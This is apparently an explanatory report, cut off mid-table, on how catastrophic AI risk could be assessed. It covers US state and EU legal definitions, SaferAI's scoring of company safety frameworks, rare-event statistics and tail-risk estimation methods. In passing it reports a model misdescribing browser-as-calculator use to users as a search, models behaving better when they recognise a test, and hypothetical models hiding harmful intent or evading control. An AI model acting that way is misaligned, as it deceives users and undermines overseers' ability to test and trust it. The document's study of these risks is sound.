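# Guidance on assessing catastrophic risks from AI: what it could contain and who should write it

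## What would guidance on catastrophic AI risk have to do, and what is missing now?

Guidance on catastrophic AI risk is published advice on how to work out whether an AI system could contribute to very large-scale harm, how likely that harm is, and whether the risk is low enough to accept. Harm on this scale usually means mass deaths or billions of dollars in damage. The main users would be the companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time) and the officials and outside experts who check their work. Laws in California, New York and the European Union now require the largest developers to assess such risks or to report on how they do it, but none of these laws sets out a method.

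### From a capability to a risk

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists the sequence of stages that most risk management standards share: planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. Planning sets the scope and criteria for the risk assessment, which consists of identification, analysis and evaluation. Mitigation then reduces any risk found to be too high.

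Criminals might use an AI model to help them attack a power grid. To identify this risk, an assessor describes how it could happen: the group uses the model to find a flaw in a utility's software, gets into the network, reaches the controls and shuts down substations in midwinter, and people who depend on heating or medical equipment die. In the analysis stage, the assessor estimates how many groups would try this in a year, how often each step would succeed, how much the model would improve their odds, and how much damage would result. In the evaluation stage, someone compares these estimates with a level of acceptable risk and decides whether to release the model, add safeguards or hold it back.

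Suppose, for illustration, that ten groups a year attempt the attack, one attempt in 1,000 succeeds without AI, and a success kills 100 people. The expected toll is 10 × 0.001 × 100, or one death a year. If the model raises each group's chance of success to one in 200, the expected toll rises to five deaths a year. The increase in the attackers' chance of success is the model's "uplift", and the four additional expected deaths a year are the risk it adds.

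The model's skill at finding software flaws is only one factor in this calculation. A capability evaluation tests what the system can do, so it measures only that skill. The same model would add very little risk if every utility kept its controls off the internet, and a great deal if fifty groups wanted to attack instead of ten. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats capabilities as sources of risk and reserves the word "risk" for what results when capabilities interact with attackers, targets and defences. A risk model is an explicit account of how these lead to harm, with estimates of likelihood and damage.

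### Guidance, standards, codes and rules

Documents that explain how to build such an account differ in legal force. Guidance in the narrow sense, such as the guidance the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes, binds nobody. A committee of interested parties writes a consensus standard under the rules of a standards organisation such as ISO, and companies usually adopt it by choice or because a contract requires it. A code of practice, in the EU's sense, is a voluntary document that gives companies an approved way to show that they comply with a particular law. Binding rules are statutes and regulations, with penalties for breaking them.

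These categories overlap. The EU AI Act lets a company rely on a code of practice until a European "harmonised standard" appears. A company that complies with that standard is then legally presumed to have met the duties the standard covers. A company that follows neither must show the Commission an adequate alternative, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page. Even non-binding advice can matter, both in court and outside it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes its guidelines on general-purpose AI as not legally binding, but adds that the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

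Voluntary American guidance would also have some legal effect. California and New York both require large developers to describe how they incorporate national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices into their safety frameworks. Neither state requires companies to adopt a particular standard, but as soon as a credible federal document on risk assessment was published, companies would have to explain publicly whether and how they use it.

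Existing standards do not provide this guidance. ISO 31000 covers risk management for any organisation, and ISO/IEC 23894 applies it to AI, but Ziosi and colleagues point out that most AI-specific standards predate frontier AI and address narrow systems. An assessor can start from a narrow system's intended use, but a frontier model has no short list of uses, and its capabilities depend on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it. Ziosi and colleagues judge that frameworks for anticipating its misuse are still immature.

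### What the laws define and require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, on 29 September 2025, with effect from 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The enacted text, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's handling of a frontier model would "materially contribute to the death of, or serious injury to," over 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property. The harm must arise "from a single incident" in which the model does one of three things:

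- it gives "expert-level assistance" to someone making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- it carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that people can already get in similar form from a source other than this general type of AI model. It also excludes lawful federal activity, and harm from a combination of software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

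To apply this definition, an assessor has to estimate injuries and losses per incident, judge how much of the harm the model accounts for, and compare the model's answers with what a library or search engine would supply. The definition doesn't specify a probability, so the developer has to decide whether a one-in-a-thousand chance is "material".

In the grid example, the cyberattack clause applies if the model runs the attack by itself, but not if criminals direct it step by step, because humans are then supervising it. The clause on expert assistance doesn't apply either, because it covers only weapons of mass destruction. On a plain reading, criminals could use AI to black out a city and kill hundreds of people without meeting California's definition, unless the model had also escaped someone's control. Guidance that followed the statute strictly would leave out one of the scenarios that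 risk modellers study most.

SB 53's strictest requirements apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must publish a framework describing, among other things, how they set and assess the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, how they apply safeguards, how they use third-party assessors, and how they manage the risk from their own internal use of models. They must publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results with each new model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of the risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. They have to follow their frameworks and may not make materially false statements about them, but they can choose what goes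 into the assessments.

New York's RAISE Act repeats California's definition almost word for word. The amended text (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*) does not count a fall in share prices as property damage, and it requires developers to describe their frameworks "in detail". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act on 19 December 2025 and the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will have power to make rules, according to the journal version of that alert (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). New York may be able to use that power to add detail on method later. Both state laws are part of a dispute with Washington. Hochul signed the Act after President Trump issued an executive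 order aimed at limiting state regulation of AI (Morrison Foerster, *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*).

The European definition is much broader. The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the AI Act's definition of "systemic risk" as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have "a significant impact on the Union market", either because of the models' reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on areas such as public health, security, fundamental rights or society at large, and it must be one that "can be propagated at scale across the value chain". The same article defines risk as the "combination of the probability of an occurrence of harm" and its severity. A European assessor therefore has to consider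 likelihood explicitly and tie the risk to frontier capabilities, but has no set number of deaths or dollar amount of damage to use as a threshold. An AI-assisted grid attack could qualify whether or not a human directed it.

Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and intrusion. These rules have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission's enforcement starts a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

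| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Scale of harm | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property, in one incident | Same, leaving out loss of equity | "Significant impact" on the EU market; no figure |
| Probability | "Foreseeable and material" | "Foreseeable and material" | Part of the definition of risk; no figure |
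| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | "Without undue delay" |
| Sanctions and powers | Fines of up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Include information requests, access to models and recalls |

### A "state of the art" that nobody has defined

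The closest thing to official guidance on method is the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the European Commission published in July 2025. The Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* confirms that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance, and lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the Code's signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not listed.

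The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a process that closely follows the stages of identification, analysis and evaluation, no part of which appears in the two state laws. A company first identifies the systemic risks from its model and develops scenarios for each. It then analyses each risk by gathering information that does not depend on the model (incident records, market analyses, forecasts), testing the model, modelling the risk, estimating it, and monitoring what happens after release. Finally, it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The company must justify its acceptance criteria in writing. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has already reached, and may give this estimate as a time range or probability distribution.

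The difficulty comes at the modelling step, Measure 3.3. Jackson and colleagues observe that the Code calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and that experts have not agreed on what the state of the art is. The definition matters because, under a recital, companies will often need to adopt "at least the state of the art" unless they can conclusively rule out a systemic risk with something less advanced. For the grid attack, one company might submit a diagram of forty attack steps with a probability on each, and another might submit two pages of narrative. Both could call their work state of the art, and the EU's AI Office would have no agreed text to cite against either.

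There is a case for leaving the phrase open, because a method fixed in July 2025 might already look poor. Samwald and colleagues describe the search for the most effective safety methods as "an evolving challenge", and companies get credit under the Code for reaching equal or better results by other means. But two assessments of similar models may then not be comparable, and regulators want assessments largely so that they can make comparisons.

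### What companies have written for themselves

Without an official method, developers have produced their own. After the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, twelve companies published safety frameworks. These typically set "if-then" rules: if a model reaches a stated capability, the company applies stated safeguards. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve on 65 weighted criteria, which they took from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They worked at SaferAI, a research organisation that specialises in AI risk management. A score of zero meant that a framework did not mention the point, and 100% meant exemplary treatment.

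| Company | Overall score | Score for risk analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% |
| Median | 18% | 17% |

A company that copied its peers' best provision on every criterion would score 54% overall in the review. It would score only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, the lowest of the four areas, compared with 75% on governance. Companies can copy audit committees from banking, but there is no finished technique for estimating AI risk that they could copy.

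None of the twelve companies stated the risk it would tolerate as a probability combined with a severity. OpenAI defined severe harm as at least thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but gave no probability that it would accept. xAI gave a figure of more than one hundred deaths or $1 billion for misuse, but none for loss of control. Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less on quantifying their capability thresholds, and phrases such as "meaningful uplift" appeared without an explanation of how much uplift is meaningful. In a rare exception, OpenAI set its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research at a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

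Some companies have published parts of a risk assessment. Meta published threat scenarios for each catastrophic outcome it wants to prevent, and xAI set out five steps by which someone might use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon. NVIDIA's framework has a formula that multiplies likelihood, severity and observability, but Stelling and colleagues could not find a connection between the formula and any scenario. Nobody combined these parts into a published estimate, and almost no framework described how to discover kinds of risk it had not already listed.

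These scores have limits. The reviewers read only the frameworks, so a company with careful private practices scores badly if its document is thin, and a company that breaks its promises can score well. They checked whether each commitment was present, not how good it was. SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which came third. Anthropic has since replaced the version the reviewers read. Other reviews rank the companies differently. AI Lab Watch, which counts a wider range of safety work, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while SaferAI put Meta a point ahead of Google DeepMind. These limits don't affect the central finding, because anyone can check the twelve documents for a tolerated probability of harm.

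### The 2026 workshop on risk modelling

Neither law nor industry has a settled method, and researchers still have open questions too. Jackson and colleagues, mainly from SaferAI and the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, held a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, probabilistic risk modelling and AI governance. Their work was limited to cyberattacks, to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and to some forms of loss of control over AI. Their workshop paper sorts the open questions under five headings: the structure of risk models, their scope and level of detail, the evidence that goes into them, validation and updating, and the institutions that would run them.

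The field has several ways to map how a hazard leads to harm, but experts do not agree on which suits which kind of risk. There is also no objective test for whether a set of scenarios is complete. An assessor who models three routes into the power grid may have missed a fourth, so many current methods may yield only a lower bound on the total risk. This is a serious limitation for regulators, because a lower bound can show that a model is too dangerous to release but not that it is safe enough.

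The closest thing to agreement was that the field should expect to use several risk models side by side. Deciding whether a system has crossed a limit requires a different model from deciding which safeguard would help most. Assessors also have more reason to trust results that are similar across models with different assumptions.

The paper combines the discussion with its authors' later analysis and gives no count of who held which view, so it is weak evidence of how widely each opinion was held. Its main conclusion is that no ready-made technique exists. This is more believable because Jackson and colleagues had a reason to claim the opposite. Several of them had already published a method based on attack scenarios, and others had published one based on networks of linked probabilities.

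### The decisions that guidance has to make

Any document that tried to fill the gap would have to settle at least seven matters, some of which existing texts have partly settled.

- Scope: which systems and which harms the assessment covers. The EU Code applies to models, yet its signatories recognise that they should consider the software into which others may build a model. The European Commission also applies the Act's rules to AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. California's treatment of human-directed cyberattacks shows how a definition can leave out a plausible disaster.
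- The measure of harm: deaths, injuries, money or damage to rights and institutions, and whether many small incidents can add up to a catastrophe. Under the two state laws they cannot.
- Method: how to get from a capability to an estimate of harm, in how much detail, and with one risk model or several.
- Evidence: how much weight to give to test results, records of past incidents and the judgement of experts, and what to do when all of them are thin.
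- The threshold: how much risk, or how much capability, triggers which action, and who fixes the level. At present the developer does, and the frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic that SaferAI reviewed included clauses that allowed the company to judge its safeguards by what competitors do.
- Disclosure: who sees the assessment, and how much of it. California lets companies redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if they describe and justify the redaction and keep the full text for five years. Workshop participants favoured wide release of general findings, with attack details reserved for trusted technical bodies.
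- Updating: when an assessment expires. The state laws call for a yearly review of the company's framework, and the EU Code for one every twelve months or sooner if, for example, a near miss suggests that the risk is no longer acceptable. The workshop reached no agreement on frequency, but participants generally wanted new evidence, such as a much more capable model or a new kind of attack, to prompt a revision without waiting for the calendar.

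## Why can the chance of an AI catastrophe not be read off past data?

Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire by counting past fires, because they have records on millions of similar houses and next year's houses will be much like this year's. Assessors can't estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe this way. No known AI incident has reached the scale that California and New York define as catastrophic, AI systems change every few months, and nobody has a full list of the ways a disaster could happen. More data would help with only some of these problems.

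### How much a clean record can show

A record with no disasters still contains some information. Suppose an event has probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance of seeing no events at all is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance at 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np is about 3 and

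p ≈ 3/n

If an event does not occur in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its probability is about 3/n, a result known as the "rule of three". For 100 trials the rule gives 3%, and the exact bound is 2.95%. The bound is not an estimate of the probability, which could be far lower or even zero.

The same reasoning works for time. If catastrophes happen at a steady rate of r a year, the chance of none in t years is e^(−rt), and the upper bound on r is about 3/t. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so four years without a catastrophe put the bound at 0.75 a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a given year would be 53%. The clean record therefore rules out little beyond a world in which AI catastrophes happen almost every year. Getting the bound down to 1% a year would take 300 years without a catastrophe. Better record-keeping can't shorten that time,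 because there is only one world to observe.

Data on the failures of a single model build up much faster, because a company can run the model millions of times. To show that a failure happens less than once in a million uses, a tester needs about three million trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the tester needs about 4.7 million trials to support the same claim.

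Even a failure rate of one in a million may be too high. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model failing at this rate would produce one harmful output a day on average if it received a million queries a day. People send language models billions of queries a day. At a billion queries a day, keeping the average below one harmful output requires a failure rate below one in a billion. Showing that the rate is that low would take three billion trials without a harmful output, with a person or a machine checking every answer. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) treats probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion as out of reach for simple sampling.

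The probability of a harmful output is also only one factor in the probability of a catastrophe. As in the power grid example, the other factors are unknown.

### Trials that resemble real use

Three million trials support a claim about real use only if they resemble real use. Standard safety tests usually don't, because testers choose difficult or hostile prompts. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a test based on real conversations instead. The company takes recent conversations with an older model, removes the last reply, and has the new model write its own. Automated graders then count how often the new model misbehaves, which gives a forecast of its behavior after release. OpenAI later checks the forecast by repeating the count on real traffic.

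OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. If none of them contained a particular failure, the rule of three would at best put the upper bound on its rate at about one in 430,000 conversations, but OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

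For more common misbehaviour, the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, which is good enough to be useful. Some errors were much larger. For example, GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this to the user as a search. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases of this per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). They trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as web tools that behave differently. They estimate that without those differences, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. Better data and engineering can clearly reduce this obstacle.

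Realistic trials also reduce the chance that a model recognises a test and behaves better than usual. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations as tests, 5.1% of replayed ones, and almost 100% of those from traditional evaluations. However, the sample excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from software that connects to the models directly, so it would have missed a criminal who had connected a model to hacking tools.

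### Changing models, adaptive attackers and shared failures

The rule of three assumes that the probability stays the same from one trial to the next. Suppose instead that the yearly rate of catastrophe doubles as models improve. The rates over four years are then r, 2r, 4r and 8r, which add up to 15r. If no catastrophe occurs in those years, the rule bounds 15r at 3, so r is at most 0.2. The rate in the fifth year is 16r, which could be as high as 3.2 catastrophes a year. This is more than four times the bound of 0.75 that the same record gives under a constant rate, because most of the record comes from models much weaker than the next one.

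Established methods from other fields have the same weakness. Cybersecurity has ways of estimating losses from the frequency of attacks, the vulnerability of targets and the cost of each breach. Jackson and colleagues observe that these methods were designed for human attackers with fairly stable abilities. They don't allow for AI systems that attack on their own, or for capabilities that improve fast enough to turn a minor software flaw into a serious one. Testing every new model helps, but each new model has gone through few trials, and nobody can yet test future models.

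Attackers also respond to defences. Ordinary conversations are a poor guide to how a model will respond to an attacker, who can rephrase a request or repeat it many times. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five small open models, without any tricks to get round their safety training. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when the researchers drew 10,000 answers to each request, at least one was harmful for 74%. For Olmo-3-7B the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. An automated judge decided which answers were harmful, and with so many to judge, even a low rate of false alarms could account for some of these cases. Innocent rewording of a request could also change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Records of real attacks would improve the estimates, but only until attackers changed their methods.

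The rule also assumes that trials are independent. Millions of people use copies of the same model, so a single flaw can affect all of them at once. Suppose a model has a million users, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a serious failure on any day. If the failures are independent, there is about one a day, and the company soon notices. If instead a hidden condition, such as a particular date or a corrupted update, makes the model fail for everyone on one day in a million, the average is still one failure a day. But on average, more than 2,000 years would pass without any failures before a million happened at once.

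In this second case, a million clean conversations on one day amount to a single trial of the hidden condition, so collecting more of the same kind adds almost nothing. Tests under deliberately varied conditions help if the testers think of the right condition to vary.

### The incomplete list of disasters

That last difficulty is part of a more general one. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Dark Speculation* (2025) that analysts can't properly assign probabilities to events until they know what those events are. In standard probability theory, a probability is a share of a set of possible outcomes. The outcomes must be distinct and clear enough to describe, and together they must cover everything that could happen.

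Medicine usually meets these conditions. When regulators worry that a new drug might damage the liver, they already know what liver damage is, how to detect it and how harmful it is. They need to find out how often it happens at a given dose, which a trial can measure. Carpenter and colleagues note that medicine needed more than a century to develop the vocabulary, diagnostic tools and reporting systems that make such counting possible.

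Economists use the term "Knightian uncertainty", after Frank Knight, for cases in which people can list the possible events but can't put probabilities on them. Carpenter and colleagues place frontier AI in a worse position, which the economists John Kay and Mervyn King call "radical uncertainty", where nobody has even thought of some of the relevant events. Carpenter and colleagues divide possible catastrophes into those that people have observed, those they have only imagined, and those nobody has imagined. Methods that rely on historical data cover only the observed events, and ordinary scenario planning adds the imagined ones.

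The gap affects even the simplest insurance model. Insurers often write the total loss over a period as

X = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

where N is the number of disasters and each Z is the loss from one of them. To use the formula, an analyst needs a probability distribution for N and another for the size of Z. Both depend on what kinds of disaster are possible. A grid failure, an engineered pathogen and a military escalation would probably have very different distributions, and an unimagined disaster has none at all.

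An assessor could complete the list by adding an entry for "anything else". The probabilities would then add up to one, but the assessor would still not know how large to make that entry. One assessor might give it 1% and another 50%, and no historical record could show which was right. Existing lists also repeat some of the events that people have imagined. Jackson and colleagues note that the MIT AI Risk Repository, a large public catalogue of AI risks, contains many overlapping entries, so adding up a probability for each would count some disasters twice.

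Carpenter and colleagues also warn of what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the "Lucretius problem", the habit of assuming that the worst event so far is the worst that could happen. A town makes this mistake when it builds its flood wall only as high as the highest flood on record.

It is unsafe to assume that the worst disaster so far is the worst that can happen, even if the process that produces disasters never changes. In that case, each of the first ten disasters is equally likely to be the largest, so after nine disasters there is a one-in-ten chance that the tenth will set a new record. The chance that at least one of the next nine will do so is one in two. If the technology behind the disasters is becoming more powerful, these chances are higher still. AI has not yet caused a catastrophe, so assessors who made this assumption would treat today's smaller incidents as the limit.

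More data on known kinds of failure can't complete the list of possible failures. New incidents and near misses can add to it, but usually after the fact. Carpenter and colleagues want teams of scenario writers and insurance underwriters to extend it in advance. That can reduce the number of unimagined disasters, but no one could tell how many remained.

### Estimating failures too rare to find

An assessor who knows which behaviour to worry about may have better ways to measure it than waiting for it to appear. AI companies usually search for dangerous behaviour with a red team, a group that acts as attackers and looks for inputs that make the model misbehave. The company then trains the model until those inputs stop working. When the red team finds nothing more, the company has another record with no observed failures.

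*Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, by the Alignment Research Center (a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety), explains why a model may still be dangerous after passing a red team's tests. Users may try inputs that the red team never considered, or search harder for harmful ones. A model that intends harm might also behave well whenever it suspects it is being tested. There are so many possible inputs that a search can easily miss a failure that happens once in a trillion cases.

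ARC proposed estimating the probability of failure without finding an example of it. Let M be the model, D a process that produces inputs, and C a detector that returns 1 if an action is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. The aim is to estimate

P(C(M(x)) = 1), for inputs x drawn from D

by studying the structure of the network. Suppose the detector reacts only when 20 internal features of an action are all extreme at once, and each is extreme in one case out of 100. If the features are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is (1/100)^20, or 10^−40. No amount of sampling could measure a number that small, but an analyst could calculate it from 20 measurements that are each easy to make.

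The calculation relies on the 20 features being independent. If the same cause makes them all extreme together, the true probability is one in 100. ARC found a similar flaw in its first general method, which approximates the range of activity in each layer of the network from the layer before it, continuing to the output. The approximation can fail to capture how layers are related. In ARC's example, a network computes a complicated yes-or-no answer twice and checks whether the two answers match. They always match, but the method treats them as two separate coin flips and puts the chance at 50%.

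ARC doesn't think the estimates have to be very accurate. A model that is secretly waiting for a chance to do harm should have a much higher probability of catastrophic action than a harmless one, so a rough estimate might be enough to distinguish them. But ARC says it does not know how to build a suitable detector. And if a model is waiting for an event that its testers can't foresee, their test inputs won't include it and the estimate will miss the danger.

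Results since then have been mixed. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested several methods for estimating how likely small language models are to produce a particular rare word or word fragment. ARC's preferred approach, which extrapolates from the network's internal activity, did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling, an older statistical technique that samples where the rare event is more common and then corrects for the resulting bias.

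ARC had more success in 2026 with simple networks whose connections it had set at random. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated a network's average output from its connections alone, sometimes with less than a hundredth of the computation that sampling needed for the same accuracy. N samples give almost no information about probabilities well below one in N. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the new method sometimes came within 30% of the right answer for probabilities 100 times lower than one in N, with a similar amount of computation.

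These networks were untrained, however, and training creates the kind of structure that the method ignores. *AlgZoo*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), says that matching sampling on a trained network with 432 parameters would be "a major research breakthrough". Frontier models have many billions of parameters, so an assessor can't use ARC's approach on a real system today.

Angell and colleagues used a statistical method, with results closer to practical use. They applied importance sampling to whole replies. They altered a model's internal activity to make it less safe, collected harmful replies from the altered version, and weighted each reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. A reply that the altered model is 1,000 times more likely to give therefore counts as a thousandth of a case. The method matched brute-force sampling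 with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 replies. It requires access to the inside of the model, which outside assessors often lack.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate the probability of a rare event from the model's answers alone, by working through a series of less rare events. If one reply in ten passes a first level of severity, one in ten of those passes a second, and one in ten of those passes a third, the probability of reaching the third level is one in 1,000. Eshra and colleagues used as few as 200 queries to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced extremely long replies, which waste computing power but endanger nobody. The prompts came from a mathematical process that strings words and word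 fragments together, and Eshra and colleagues warn that the results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from a small set of test queries to the worst result that a much larger number of users would see. This method assumes that future queries will resemble past ones, which is least likely when a new model attracts new uses or new attackers. All of these techniques reduce the number of trials needed to measure a known kind of failure, but they cannot predict which inputs a model will receive in use or measure a failure that nobody has defined.

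### Earlier attempts to put numbers on existential risk

Researchers who study other threats to civilisation have faced the same shortage of data for longer. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2024; first published in 2020) examines 67 published claims about the probability of 13 kinds of hazard, including asteroids, pandemics, nuclear war and AI. It rates each method used for rigour, treatment of uncertainty, ease of use by a small research group, and usefulness to decision-makers.

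| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophical arguments about humanity's place in history | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation from past events and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees (diagrams that trace a failure back to its causes) | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks (linked probabilities) | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
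| Adapting large scientific models, such as climate models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's judgement | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Surveys of experts | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Surveys weighted by each expert's reliability | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured expert elicitation | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

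The ratings are informal judgements, and the reviewers were less confident about several of them. But good evidence supports the low marks for extrapolation. Two groups of researchers used the same simple model to estimate the risk that experiments on influenza viruses would start a pandemic. Both multiplied the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it would spread, but they disagreed so much about those inputs that their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million.

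Beard and colleagues also describe a bias that better record-keeping cannot remove. If a disaster had wiped out humanity, nobody would be here to record it, so every surviving civilisation finds no such disaster in its history, however likely one was. This bias matters most for extinction risks and much less for a catastrophe of the size that California defines, which would leave plenty of witnesses.

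Nearly half of the sources in the review, including every source that discussed AI, relied at least partly on someone's opinion, without a specific model or data behind it. Many sciences use expert opinion when data are scarce, and the reviewers objected only to how researchers had collected and reported it. Few of the individuals who gave estimates had practised judging their own uncertainty, although a few hours of training can improve this skill. Many surveys also paid little attention to who took part or how reliable the answers were.

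Beard and colleagues complained mainly that researchers went on citing poorly made estimates when better ones existed, and often left out the reasoning and the range of uncertainty. They blame concern for reputation, because an author who admits uncertainty looks less credible and one who sets out each step gives critics something to attack. Work on AI risk models has advanced since 2020, so the review's description of the field is out of date. But a company that has to publish a risk assessment has the same reasons to give a single confident figure, as well as commercial ones.

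## What have researchers asked NIST to write, and what has it written?

In 2021 NIST asked the public what a planned AI Risk Management Framework should contain. The framework would be voluntary guidance for organisations that build, use or evaluate AI. Seth Baum submitted comments for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank that studies threats to civilisation. Baum asked NIST to put risks to society "front and center" and to cover catastrophic risks explicitly. Baum said these risks could come from AI in critical infrastructure, the most advanced general-purpose models and deliberate misuse.

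The institute's central request was for procedures that respond properly to events with a low probability and a high severity. Baum suggested a formula that engineers and public health officials already use:

R = P × C

Here P is the probability that an event happens within a stated period, C is its consequence, and R is the risk. Suppose one failure has a one-in-ten chance of happening this year and would kill five people, while another has a one-in-10,000 chance and would kill 100,000. An assessor who starts with the most likely events would deal with the first failure before the second, even though the formula gives 0.5 expected deaths for the first and ten for the second.

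Baum also wanted C to include harm to society, not only to the company. A company worth $10 billion can't lose much more than that, so if it counts only its own losses, a disaster that costs society $500 billion looks about fifty times smaller than it is.

In the comments, Baum expected many AI developers to struggle to estimate either P or C, especially for new or rare events. They might do better at judging specific factors that make a disaster more likely or more severe, but experts did not agree on how those factors affect the risk. Baum suggested that NIST do research to fill this gap, using risk models from AI safety.

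### The guidance drafted at Berkeley

NIST's 2021 concept paper for the framework had already mentioned "low probability, high consequence effects" and the need to keep increasingly powerful systems aligned with human intentions. But NIST wanted "actionable guidance that is broadly adoptable", and general warnings about catastrophe did not qualify. Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) tried to write such guidance in *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*. The four researchers, at the University of California, Berkeley, assumed that NIST might lack the resources to write in-depth guidance on catastrophes itself. They revised their draft in February 2023, a month after the framework came out, so that companies could use it as a supplement.

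They set strict conditions for each piece they proposed for the first version. It had to be short, cheap to follow, compatible with companies' existing risk management, and likely to remain usable for ten years. NIST had to be able to drop one piece without damaging the others. An auditor had to be able to check that a company had followed each step, even if nobody could yet measure the probability of the harm. Largely because of this last condition, the draft consists mainly of things to look for and write down.

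The framework sorts the work into four functions, called Map, Measure, Manage and Govern. Barrett and colleagues drafted text for three of them and left most of the fourth for a later "profile", a supplement that applies the framework to one kind of system or problem.

| Function | Purpose | Drafted for the first version | Suggested for a later profile on general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|---|
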